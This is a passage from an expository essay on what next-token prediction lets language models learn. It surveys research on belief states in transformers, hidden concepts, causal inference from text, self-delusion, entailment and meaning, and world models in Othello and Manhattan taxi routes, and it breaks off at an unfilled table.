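The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. For the even process, the predictor starts with 2/3 for even and 1/3 for odd. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The process could have been in the even state and written the first 1 of a pair, with probability 2/3 × 1/2, or in the odd state and written the second, with probability 1/3 × 1. Both probabilities are 1/3, so the new belief is 1/2 for each state. Another 1 returns the belief to 2/3 and 1/3. After the first 0, the predictor always knows the state.

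In other processes the predictor never becomes certain. Shai and colleagues used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C. At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then has an 85% chance of outputting the letter that matches the state it is now in, and a 7.5% chance of outputting each of the other letters.

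After reading AA, an ideal observer of Mess3 is 97% sure that the process is in the first state. After AB, it assigns the three states probabilities of 36%, 59% and 5%. Longer strings keep producing new beliefs, so perfect prediction requires infinitely many causal states, although the process itself has only three states. Predicting a process can therefore take much more memory than generating it. If we plot every belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

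### Reading beliefs from trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences without showing it the hidden states. They then looked for the beliefs in its residual stream, the list of numbers (64 in this model) that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer adds to.

Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal belief for each input. They then fitted a linear probe, which estimates each of the three probabilities as a constant plus a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. The estimates closely reproduced the fractal.

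A probe with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so several checks tested for this. The fit was poor early in training and improved gradually. A probe fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one made the probe place every point near the centre of the triangle.

These checks are good evidence that training produced the pattern. But in Mess3, anyone who knows the correct probabilities for the next letter can calculate the belief from them with a linear formula. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the transformer had information about anything beyond the next letter.

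A second, more informative experiment used a process that writes two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who starts in the middle can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. If the transformer had kept only what it needed to predict the next bit, it would have merged the beliefs that give the same probabilities.

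The transformer represented them differently. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the beliefs their probe read from the transformer with the distances between the ideal beliefs. The R², a measure of fit whose maximum is 1, was 0.95. It was 0.31 when they compared the probe's distances with differences in the next-bit probabilities.

The probe succeeded only when it read all the layers together, because no single layer contained the whole belief. The last layer didn't need to contain it, since that layer only has to produce the next prediction.

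These transformers pass the first of the three tests for knowledge, that the state carries the information. In the second experiment, they also kept information about the more distant future that they didn't need for the next prediction. But the processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformers use the beliefs to do Bayesian updating. Training tends to produce a linear representation of the beliefs, but the theory doesn't require one. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

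*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how a transformer arrives at these beliefs. It reports two fractals with clearly different shapes in transformers trained on Mess3. The one in the final layer matches the ideal beliefs. The other appears earlier, just after the attention step, which adds up contributions from earlier tokens and gives less weight to more distant ones. Later steps transform the result. A transformer can therefore end up with nearly the right beliefs without updating them one token at a time as the formula does.

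For larger processes, a belief over every combination of hidden facts would have far more dimensions than a residual stream. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer divides such a belief into parts. They ran five independent hidden processes side by side, each described by a three-dimensional belief, and gave each combination of the five outputs its own token. The transformer saw 432 arbitrary tokens, with no indication that each one combined five outputs.

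A joint belief would have 3⁵ = 243 entries that must add up to 1, so it could vary in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or ten in all. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Each process had its own directions in the residual stream, at nearly right angles to those of the others.

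The 2026 experiments also included a case in which keeping a separate belief about each process loses information. The researchers replaced some tokens at random, so that a token was either good evidence about all five processes or about none. Even at high noise levels, the transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded them to predict better. They therefore first learned a simpler, less accurate model of the process. This could help explain how larger models represent a world with many parts, but the evidence so far comes from small, artificial processes.

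### Concepts behind the text

In all these experiments, the researchers designed the hidden states, but nobody has a list of the hidden states behind natural text. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) instead assume that some set of hidden concepts produces the text, and work out what this implies about a perfectly trained model's representations.

Let c be a combination of values for all the concepts, such as "English, about sport, in the past tense". Each concept has a finite number of possible values, and the concepts can influence one another in any way. Together they produce the context, x, and the next token, y:

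P(x, y) = Σ_c P(c) P(x | c) P(y | c)

According to this formula, once we know the concepts, the context is of no further help in predicting the next token.

A language model represents the context as a list of numbers, f(x), and each token as another list of the same length, g(y). It makes the probability of a token proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where the dot means that we multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The theorem relates f(x) to the concepts in four steps:

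1. For a perfectly trained model, Bayes' rule gives log P(y | x) = log P(y | c) + log P(c | x) − log P(c | x, y) for every combination c.
2. Average both sides over c, weighting each combination by P(c | y). The left side stays the same because it doesn't contain c. The term log P(c | x) becomes a weighted sum of the log posteriors, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the concepts given the context.
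3. Subtract the same equation for a reference token, y₀. The left side becomes f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).
4. Repeat this for as many tokens as f(x) has entries, and solve the equations for f(x).

The result is

f(x) = A [log P(c | x)] + b − error

where the square brackets stand for the list of log posteriors, one for each combination of concepts, and A and b don't depend on the context. The error comes from the term log P(c | x, y). If it is small, the representation is approximately a linear transformation of the log posteriors.

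The fourth step works only if the equations are independent. This requires enough tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in different directions, which Liu and colleagues call the diversity condition. Randomly initialised and trained parameters would almost never violate it.

The theorem offers an explanation for why, in language models, the difference between the representations of "king" and "queen" resembles the difference between those of "man" and "woman". Only gender changes within each pair, so only the log posteriors for gender change, and A maps equal changes in log posteriors to equal changes in representation.

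The theorem depends much more on its other assumptions. The model has to fit the next-token probabilities perfectly, and the concepts have to account for the whole connection between the context and the next token. The innkeeper's bridge doesn't meet the second requirement. Even when the bridge is open, "early" follows "Leave" one time in five and "Return" one time in four, so the first word still helps predict the next one after we know about the bridge. We could always add concepts until they account for the whole connection. Causal states, for example, are defined so that the past and future are independent once we know the state. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that people would recognise the resulting variables as concepts.

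The context and the next token together must also leave almost no doubt about the concepts. Given the note "Leave early", there is still a 1/4 chance that the bridge is open, so the approximation doesn't apply to whether it is open. In general, the theorem guarantees nothing about facts that the text leaves uncertain.

For the error to be small, the tokens used in the derivation must also imply almost the same probabilities for the concepts. But the entries of A come from the differences between those probabilities, so the condition that reduces the error can also reduce the part of the representation that depends on the concepts.

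Even when the approximation is good, we may not be able to recover the concepts from the representation. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, whereas f(x) typically has a few thousand entries. Many different sets of log posteriors could then produce the same representation. The theorem is weaker than identifiability in the usual sense, in which the data determines the latent variable up to some kind of relabelling, although Liu and colleagues call it an identifiability result.

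Their experiments support the theorem only indirectly. In simulations, adding observed variables made the concepts easier to infer, and a linear classifier then read them more accurately. For real language models, they used pairs of words that differed in only one of 27 concepts. For each concept, they computed the direction in which the representation changed and trained a linear classifier to detect the concept. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, each classifier lined up with the direction for its own concept and much less with the others. But a classifier that separates two groups tends to point along the difference between them, so the classifiers would probably line up this way even if the theorem's assumptions were false.

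### Tests on the next k tokens

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, assume nothing about hidden concepts. They ask whether a test could tell a model's writing from real text. The test takes as input the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, and outputs 0 or 1. Those k tokens come either from the document or from the model. For example, the test might output 1 if it finds a grammatical mistake or a wrong calculation. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens and how often it does for the real ones.

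If a model's expected loss is δ nats per token above the entropy, no test on k tokens can have an advantage greater than √(kδ/2). For example, if the excess is 0.002 nats per token, the advantage on ten tokens is at most 0.1. But nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text, so developers can't check whether a model has come this close.

The main theorem avoids this problem by considering only tests that a recurrent network of limited size and running time could carry out. The model is also a recurrent network. The proof has five steps:

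1. Suppose a test has an advantage of a against the model. Change the model so that it gives less probability to continuations for which the test outputs 1.
2. This lowers the loss by at least a²/(4k) nats per token.
3. The changed model is a somewhat larger recurrent network, which contains the old model and the test.
4. So if the best model of the next size up doesn't lower the loss by that much, no such test exists.
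5. The loss can't fall below zero, so it can fall by that much at only a limited number of sizes. A developer who picks a size at random from a large enough range will probably find one at which it doesn't.

For ten tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the amount in the second step is 0.00025 nats per token. The developer doesn't need to know any of the tests, because minimising the loss is enough to defeat all of them. The required model size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the document's length. If the training data consists of correct calculations that a small network can check, a model that meets the theorem's conditions will nearly always write correct calculations of up to k tokens.

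This strongly supports the idea that next-token prediction can teach longer-range structure, but the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size, which real training may not do. The bound on the model's running time also grows exponentially with k. For ten tokens and an advantage of 0.1, the bound has about four thousand digits even without its unspecified constants. A model may need far less time than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any practical model will pass the tests.

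Some long running times are probably unavoidable. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone can easily write such texts by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, and a simple test can check the answer by multiplying. A next-token predictor receives the product first and must factor it, which researchers believe is infeasible for large enough numbers.

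### Different mechanisms for the same text

Even a model that passed every possible test might not have recovered the mechanism that produced the text because, as Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same process.

For example, suppose one machine writes the even process by tossing a single fair coin, as before. A second machine tosses a copper coin if it has just written a 0, and a silver coin if it has just written a pair of 1s. Both coins are fair, so the two machines produce the same distribution of text, and no amount of text could show which machine wrote it. Pasts that end in a 0 and pasts that end in a complete pair of 1s belong to the same causal state, so the smallest ideal predictor doesn't distinguish them.

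The difference matters if someone changes the machines. If the first machine gets a coin that always lands heads, it will write only 0s from its next toss on. If the second machine has its silver coin replaced with one like that, it will still write pairs of 1s, but never two pairs in a row. A predictor could assign the right probability to every text the machines had written and still have no way to tell which of these results would follow.

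## What can even a perfect predictor of text fail to learn?

With unlimited text and computing power, a model could give every next token the right probability. It would still have gaps in its knowledge, because writers often know things that a reader can't work out from what they wrote, and very different mechanisms can produce the same text. Real models have further problems because their computing power is limited.

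### Circumstances that the text leaves out

What people write depends on more than the words they have already written. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, distinguishes three probability distributions for the next token:

- **The full conditional law** is the probability of the next token given both the text so far and the relevant circumstances, such as the facts and the writer's intentions.
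- **The text-only law** is the average of the full law over all possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each one is given the text.
- **The trained model's distribution** is an approximation to the text-only law.

Suppose the innkeeper's guest has read only the word "Leave". If the bridge is closed, the next word is certain to be "early". If it is open, the probability of "early" is 1/5. The bridge is closed on three of the eight mornings when the note begins with "Leave", so the probability of "early" given only the text is 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 1/5, or 1/2. Training on more notes would help a model learn this 1/2 more exactly, but the model still couldn't determine from "Leave" whether this morning's probability is 1 or 1/5.

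We can calculate how much the missing circumstance adds to the loss. Let T be the text so far, X the next token and Z the circumstance. For a particular token, a predictor that uses the text-only law has a loss of −ln P(X | T), and one that also knows Z has a loss of −ln P(X | T, Z). The difference is

ln [P(X | T, Z) / P(X | T)] = ln [P(X, Z | T) / (P(X | T) P(Z | T))]

where the right side comes from multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by P(Z | T). The average of the right side is the conditional mutual information, I(X; Z | T), which measures how much the circumstance reveals about the next token once we know the text. The expected loss of any model therefore has three parts:

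expected loss = H(X | T, Z) + I(X; Z | T) + D(text-only law ‖ model)

Training can reduce only the last part.

After "Leave", the guest's lowest possible loss on the next word is 0.69 nats. For someone who could see the bridge, it would be 0.31, which is 0.38 lower. After "Return", seeing the bridge would not lower the loss, because the bridge is always open on those mornings. Averaged over all mornings, seeing the bridge would lower the loss by 0.12 nats on the first word and 0.25 on the second. The total, 0.37 nats, is all the information that a note carries about the bridge.

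Corielli calls the text sufficient when I(X; Z | T) is close to zero. This happens when the circumstance doesn't affect the next token, or when the text already makes the circumstance nearly certain. Liu and colleagues' result about hidden concepts also needs the second condition. Corielli suggests that programming is a favourable case because earlier code, tests and error messages put much of the relevant situation into the text.

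### A random sequence that looks like a pattern

Corielli's main example is a sequence of 0s and 1s from one of two sources, one that alternates between 0 and 1 and one that tosses a fair coin. Corielli lets the source change from time to time, but the numbers are easier to follow if both sources are equally likely at the start and the source never changes.

Suppose the text so far is 010. A coin alternates twice in a row with probability 1/4, and the alternating source always does, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the alternating source. It therefore has probability 0.8, and the next digit is 1 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

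If the source is the coin, the right probability is 0.5, and the predictor's expected loss is 1.74 bits instead of 1. If it is the alternating source, the loss is 0.15 bits instead of 0. The average extra loss is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.74, or 0.27 bits, which is the conditional mutual information.

When the source is the coin, the predictor is too certain by an amount Corielli calls the "sufficiency gap". The next toss has 1 bit of entropy, but the predictor's distribution has only 0.47 bits, so the gap is 0.53 bits. Corielli describes this as false authority. That seems a little harsh, because 90% of sequences that start with 010 do continue with a 1, and nobody who had seen only those three digits could do better. But the predictor's probabilities don't show whether this is one of the sequences where they are misleading.

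Making every prediction less certain doesn't solve the problem. Developers can do this by raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities before the system picks a token. A temperature of 2 would lower the probability of a 1 from 0.9 to 0.75. This is closer to the truth if the source is the coin, but if the source alternates, the system would pick the wrong digit 25% of the time instead of 10%.

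Information from outside the text can help. Corielli represents a search result, a measurement or the output of a program as a signal that names one of the two sources and has a reliability, r, between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2 the signal is pure noise, and at 1 it is always right. If the signal names the coin, Bayes' rule gives

P(alternating source | text, signal) = 0.8(1 − r) / (0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r)

The table shows what happens after 010 if the source is the coin and the signal correctly names it.

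| Reliability of the signal | Probability of the alternating source | Probability that the next digit is 1 | Sufficiency gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The coin becomes the more likely source only if the signal's reliability is greater than 0.8, the probability of the alternating source given the text alone. After the longer text 01010, that probability is 16/17, so the signal would have to be more than 94% reliable. Only a perfectly reliable signal closes the gap completely, because any other signal leaves some chance that the source alternates. Even a correct signal, such as an accurate search result, helps only if the model has learned how such signals relate to what comes next.

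In this simplified version, more text would also let the predictor identify the source. A coin soon repeats a digit, which rules out the alternating source. Circumstances that last a long time and keep influencing the text are therefore much less of a problem than those that change often or leave few traces.

### The same data from different causes

Suppose an inn's logbook records, for every evening, whether the lamp outside was lit (X = 1) and whether guests came (Y = 1). Each happens on half of all evenings, and X and Y match on 90% of evenings. Guests may come because they see the lamp, or the innkeeper may light the lamp when guests arrive.

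If the lamp causes guests to come, it is lit at random on half of the evenings, and guests come with probability 0.9 when it is lit and 0.1 when it is dark. If guests cause the lamp to be lit, they come at random on half of the evenings, and the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 when they come and 0.1 when they don't. In both cases, the probability is 0.45 for a lit lamp with guests, 0.45 for a dark lamp without guests, and 0.05 for each of the other combinations. A perfect predictor of the logbook would therefore assign the same probabilities in either case.

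Now suppose a stranger lights the lamp, regardless of what the innkeeper would have done. Researchers write this intervention as do(X = 1) to distinguish it from seeing that X is 1.

| Probability | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Guests, given that we see a lit lamp: P(Y = 1 \| X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Guests, if a stranger lights the lamp: P(Y = 1 \| do(X = 1)) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A lit lamp, if a stranger brings guests: P(X = 1 \| do(Y = 1)) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

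Reading the logbook in the opposite order doesn't help, because forward and reverse prediction learn the same four probabilities. There could also be a common cause, such as a festival that attracts guests and leads the innkeeper to light the lamp. In that case, intervening on either variable would not affect the other.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this problem is general. They use a hierarchy of questions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced:

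- Association: how likely are guests if we see that the lamp is lit?
- Intervention: how likely are guests if we light the lamp ourselves?
- Counterfactual: the lamp was lit last night and guests came. Would they have come if it had been dark?

They describe the world with a structural causal model. It has hidden variables with given probabilities, and a function for each observed variable that calculates its value from the hidden variables and other observed ones. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value. The theorem is that the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next, meaning that a structural causal model picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions.

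The proof of that step constructs a second model with the same observations but different causal effects. If the observed variables depend on one another, the second model has a single hidden variable that determines all their values, with the same joint probabilities as before, and no observed variable affects any other.

Observed variables can be independent even when one has a real effect on another. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a medical treatment and four equally common types of patient.

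| Takes the treatment by choice | Recovers | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

The treatment would help only patients who don't take it. If doctors gave it to everyone, three quarters would recover. But it looks useless, because half of the patients who take it recover, and so do half of those who don't.

An experiment would reveal this effect, but experiments have limits too. Suppose a trial finds that half of treated patients survive, and so do half of untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have survived without the treatment in the second. No trial can distinguish these cases, because nobody can both give a patient the treatment and withhold it.

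We can overcome these limits with extra assumptions, but not with more observations or computing power. The assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observations. For example, if we already know that the innkeeper lights the lamp before any guests set out, and that the lamp and the guests have no common cause, we can conclude from the logbook that lighting the lamp raises the probability of guests to 0.9. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that much of the research on causal inference consists of finding assumptions that allow such conclusions.

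### Text that reports experiments

Unlike the logbook, most text contains more than observations. People write about what happened when they changed something, and scientists publish the results of experiments. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl states that purely observational information cannot answer questions about interventions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte accept this in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (2025), but deny that it limits next-token predictors to associations. A model receives its text passively, but the text can describe interventions. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks, then eats a cake and grows.

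They tested this with artificial text about small causal systems. Each system had four variables, and each variable was the sum of a constant, random noise and a weighted sum of the variables before it. The four constants and six weights could each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. Each system had an arbitrary four-letter name.

The training text contained two kinds of strings. Data strings listed a system's name, up to two interventions, and a noisy sample of the resulting values. Inference strings contained a system's name, one or two observations, and up to two interventions, followed by the correct answers to a counterfactual question about the system. For 1,000 systems, the text had only data strings.

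Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token of these strings, then asked it counterfactual questions. Its estimates of the variables' average values were off by an average of 0.017 for systems with both kinds of strings and 0.016 for the 1,000 systems with only data strings. On those 1,000 systems, a baseline that always gave the same answer was off by 2.237. The transformer can't have memorised the answers for them, because those answers weren't in its training text.

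They also used linear probes to try to read the constants and weights from the transformer's activations after it had processed a system's name. In the best layer for each number, the probe's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, compared with 33% for random guessing. In one example, they edited the activations so that the probe read a weight as 1 instead of 0. The transformer's answers then changed to match a system with that weight, which is good evidence that it was using the representation.

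The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because the training text contained reports of interventions and correct counterfactual answers for other systems. But it shows that a model trained on next-token prediction can combine the two kinds of information and apply them to systems for which only one kind is available.

But the transformer never had to work out the direction of a cause, because in every system, variables could affect only later ones. With that order known and independent noise, ordinary observations would have been enough to determine all the weights. A harder test would include pairs of systems, like the lamp and the guests, that only reports of interventions could distinguish. Real reports are also less complete, and some are wrong.

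### A model's own words as evidence

A model that writes text faces another causal problem, because it can treat its own words as evidence about the world. Suppose it has learned from an innkeeper's logbook in which each note is followed by the state of the bridge, "closed" or "open". If the model itself writes "Leave early" and then predicts the next word, it will give "closed" a probability of 3/4. That would be right if the innkeeper had written the note after checking the bridge. But the model wrote it without any information about the bridge, so the right probability is still 1/4.

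*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this kind of mistake a self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in the records, opening a box always leads to the prize. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice as the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is 1/2.

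To avoid the mistake, the model must treat its own choice as an intervention. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box that the model opens,

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The model's choice then says nothing about where the prize is, though what it finds in the box still does.

Self-delusion can continue even when the model gets feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert gambler with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The gambler knows which machine is best but is careless, and picks it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

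Suppose a model imitating this expert happens to pick the third machine and wins nothing. If the model treats the choice as the expert's, that choice is six times as likely if the third machine is best as if any other particular machine is. The loss is only a third as likely if the third machine is best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds that the third machine is best, even though it paid nothing.

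In two of three simulated runs of twenty rounds each, a program that reasoned this way settled on a wrong machine. A program that treated its choices as interventions picked the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in each of its three runs. Three runs are very few, but the calculation explains why the first program got stuck.

For language models, the hidden information is whatever the writers knew and the model doesn't. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says, as a guess, that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The people who wrote such statements in its training text had usually seen a menu, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and keeps returning to it even after the customer corrects the mistake. They also warn that if developers add a model's output to its later training data, the model will learn to confirm its own errors.

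The proposed remedy is to let the model act during training and then ask an expert who knows the hidden information what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the sequence continues with the action the model took. A fixed collection of text can't supply these answers, because the people who wrote it weren't responding to the model's choices.

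The problem is small when the model soon receives good information about the hidden facts, as when a customer pastes in the whole menu. Ortega and colleagues calculated the probabilities in their examples exactly but did not measure how often trained language models make the mistake. Reinforcement learning also trains current systems on their own answers, so the argument applies most directly to models trained only on next-token prediction.

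### Meaning from form alone

Bender and Koller also argue that something is missing from the text. They define meaning in terms of what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language, whereas a language model's training data consists only of linguistic forms. They conclude that next-token prediction "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

In Bender and Koller's story about the octopus, a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks for help making a weapon from some sticks. They argue that the octopus, which has never seen a bear or a stick, would not know what to suggest.

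One reply is that text contains evidence of writers' intentions, because those intentions affect which sentences they write. After "I have two cats", a writer is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which would be a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which would be redundant. "One is orange" is much more likely. A model that predicts such sequences perfectly might therefore have to represent some of what the sentences mean. Several mathematical results concern how much of that meaning can be recovered from text.

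Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied assertions, such as a line in a computer program that checks whether two expressions are equal. They asked whether a system could use assertions to give any two expressions with the same meaning the same representation. It can if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. If an expression's value can depend on its context, as the value of "today" does in English, the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it, however long it ran. This result covers the worst case, and ordinary text has many clues to meaning besides assertions.

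Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reach a more positive result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. Their simplest proof assumes speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe, with equal probabilities. For such speakers, x entails y if and only if

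P(x, then y) = P(x, then x again)

The proof starts with a speaker who has just said x. In any situation where x and y are both true, the speaker is equally likely to say y or to repeat x. If there is also a situation where x is true and y is false, the speaker might repeat x there but would never say y, so repeating x is more likely overall. The two probabilities are therefore equal only if no such situation exists, which is what it means for x to entail y.

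For example, suppose a neighbour is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and the language has only three sentences: "no cats", "at least one cat" and "two cats". If the neighbour has two cats, two of the sentences are true. Otherwise, only one is.

| Two sentences in a row | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Two cats", then "at least one cat" | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| "Two cats", then "two cats" | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
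| "At least one cat", then "two cats" | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| "At least one cat", then "at least one cat" | 1/3 × 1 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so "two cats" entails "at least one cat". The last two differ, so "at least one cat" does not entail "two cats". Someone could work this out from the probabilities alone, without knowing what a cat is.

Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes speakers who try to be both informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. For them, x entails y if and only if

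P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

This means that adding y after x is exactly as pointless as saying y twice. A more general theorem covers any relation between meanings, provided that a difference in meaning always changes the probability of some text. But the theorem doesn't give a method for working out the relation from the probabilities, and there may be no program that can do it.

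Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A model could need less data by generalising, but the formula depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that a model can estimate its frequency badly with almost no effect on its loss.

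These theorems refute Bender and Koller only if entailment is enough for meaning. Some philosophers hold that the meaning of a sentence is what it entails and what entails it. For Bender and Koller, a system that can infer "at least one cat" from "two cats" may still not connect the word "cat" to cats. The theorems do rule out the stronger claim that the form of a text contains no information about meaning.

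Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test that assumes informative and brief speakers on real models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama. On general collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailment from other relations much better than chance, and models that predicted text better usually did better at this. But the scores differed in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The theory implies that people will avoid a sentence that follows logically from what they have just said, whereas the models gave such sentences higher probabilities than others.

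The likely reason is that people repeat themselves far more than the theory assumes, for example when they explain or summarise something. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. Merrill and colleagues roughly calculate that this rate would be at most about one in 22,000 if speakers always avoided redundancy. The theory did better on sentences with "and" or "or", where the original test usually gave the right answers.

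The models' probabilities therefore contained information about entailment, but the formula alone would have given the wrong answer for most kinds of sentences. The researchers knew to reverse the formula because people had already labelled which sentences entailed which.

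## Do trained next-token predictors recover the rules behind their data?

Even a perfect predictor can miss facts that leave no trace in its data. But the rules of a board game, or the layout of a city's streets, determine which sequences of moves are possible, so a predictor could in principle learn them from those sequences. Researchers have tested this by training models on games, routes and simulated orbits, where they know the true rules and can calculate the true state at every step, so they can check what a model has learned.

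### The board behind Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To tell which moves are legal, a player has to know the colours of discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was only a list of the squares played, so the model never saw a board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another model, whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

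Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe misclassified at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than the same probe on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7%, compared with 26% on an untrained network.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so they also changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas the original predictions averaged 2.68 against the same moves. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

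*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two.

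Late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. At that stage most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. But changing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use the board as well as any shortcuts.

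### Why legal moves are too easy a test

A model can nearly always predict legal moves without knowing the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column.

If each of the seven columns can hold 1,000 discs, a column can contain any number from 0 to 1,000 and is full in only one of these 1,001 cases. No column is full on (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%, of boards, so a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move.

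Vafa and colleagues base their alternative on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which concerns systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the smallest such system, two prefixes (beginnings of sequences) lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. This resembles the definition of a causal state, but considers only which continuations are possible, not how probable they are.

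Two different states can share many continuations. If two boards with columns that hold 1,000 discs are identical except that one column has 500 discs on the first board and 501 on the second, the shortest continuation that is legal only on the first board is 500 more discs in that column. A test that checks only the next move would find no difference between the boards.

Vafa and colleagues therefore measure what a model accepts over whole continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%. They use three scores:

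- **Compression precision** uses two prefixes that lead to the same state. The pair passes if the model accepts the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction precision** uses prefixes that lead to different states. Among the continuations that the model accepts after only the first prefix, it is the share that really are legal only there.
- **Distinction recall** starts from the continuations that really are legal after only the first prefix, and measures how many of them the model accepts only there.

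### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these scores to models trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. One model learned from the shortest routes for real taxi trips, another from the shortest routes in simulated traffic, and a third, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 91 million random walks.

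Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes for new trips were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. But the models did much worse on the new scores, especially the two trained on shortest routes.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
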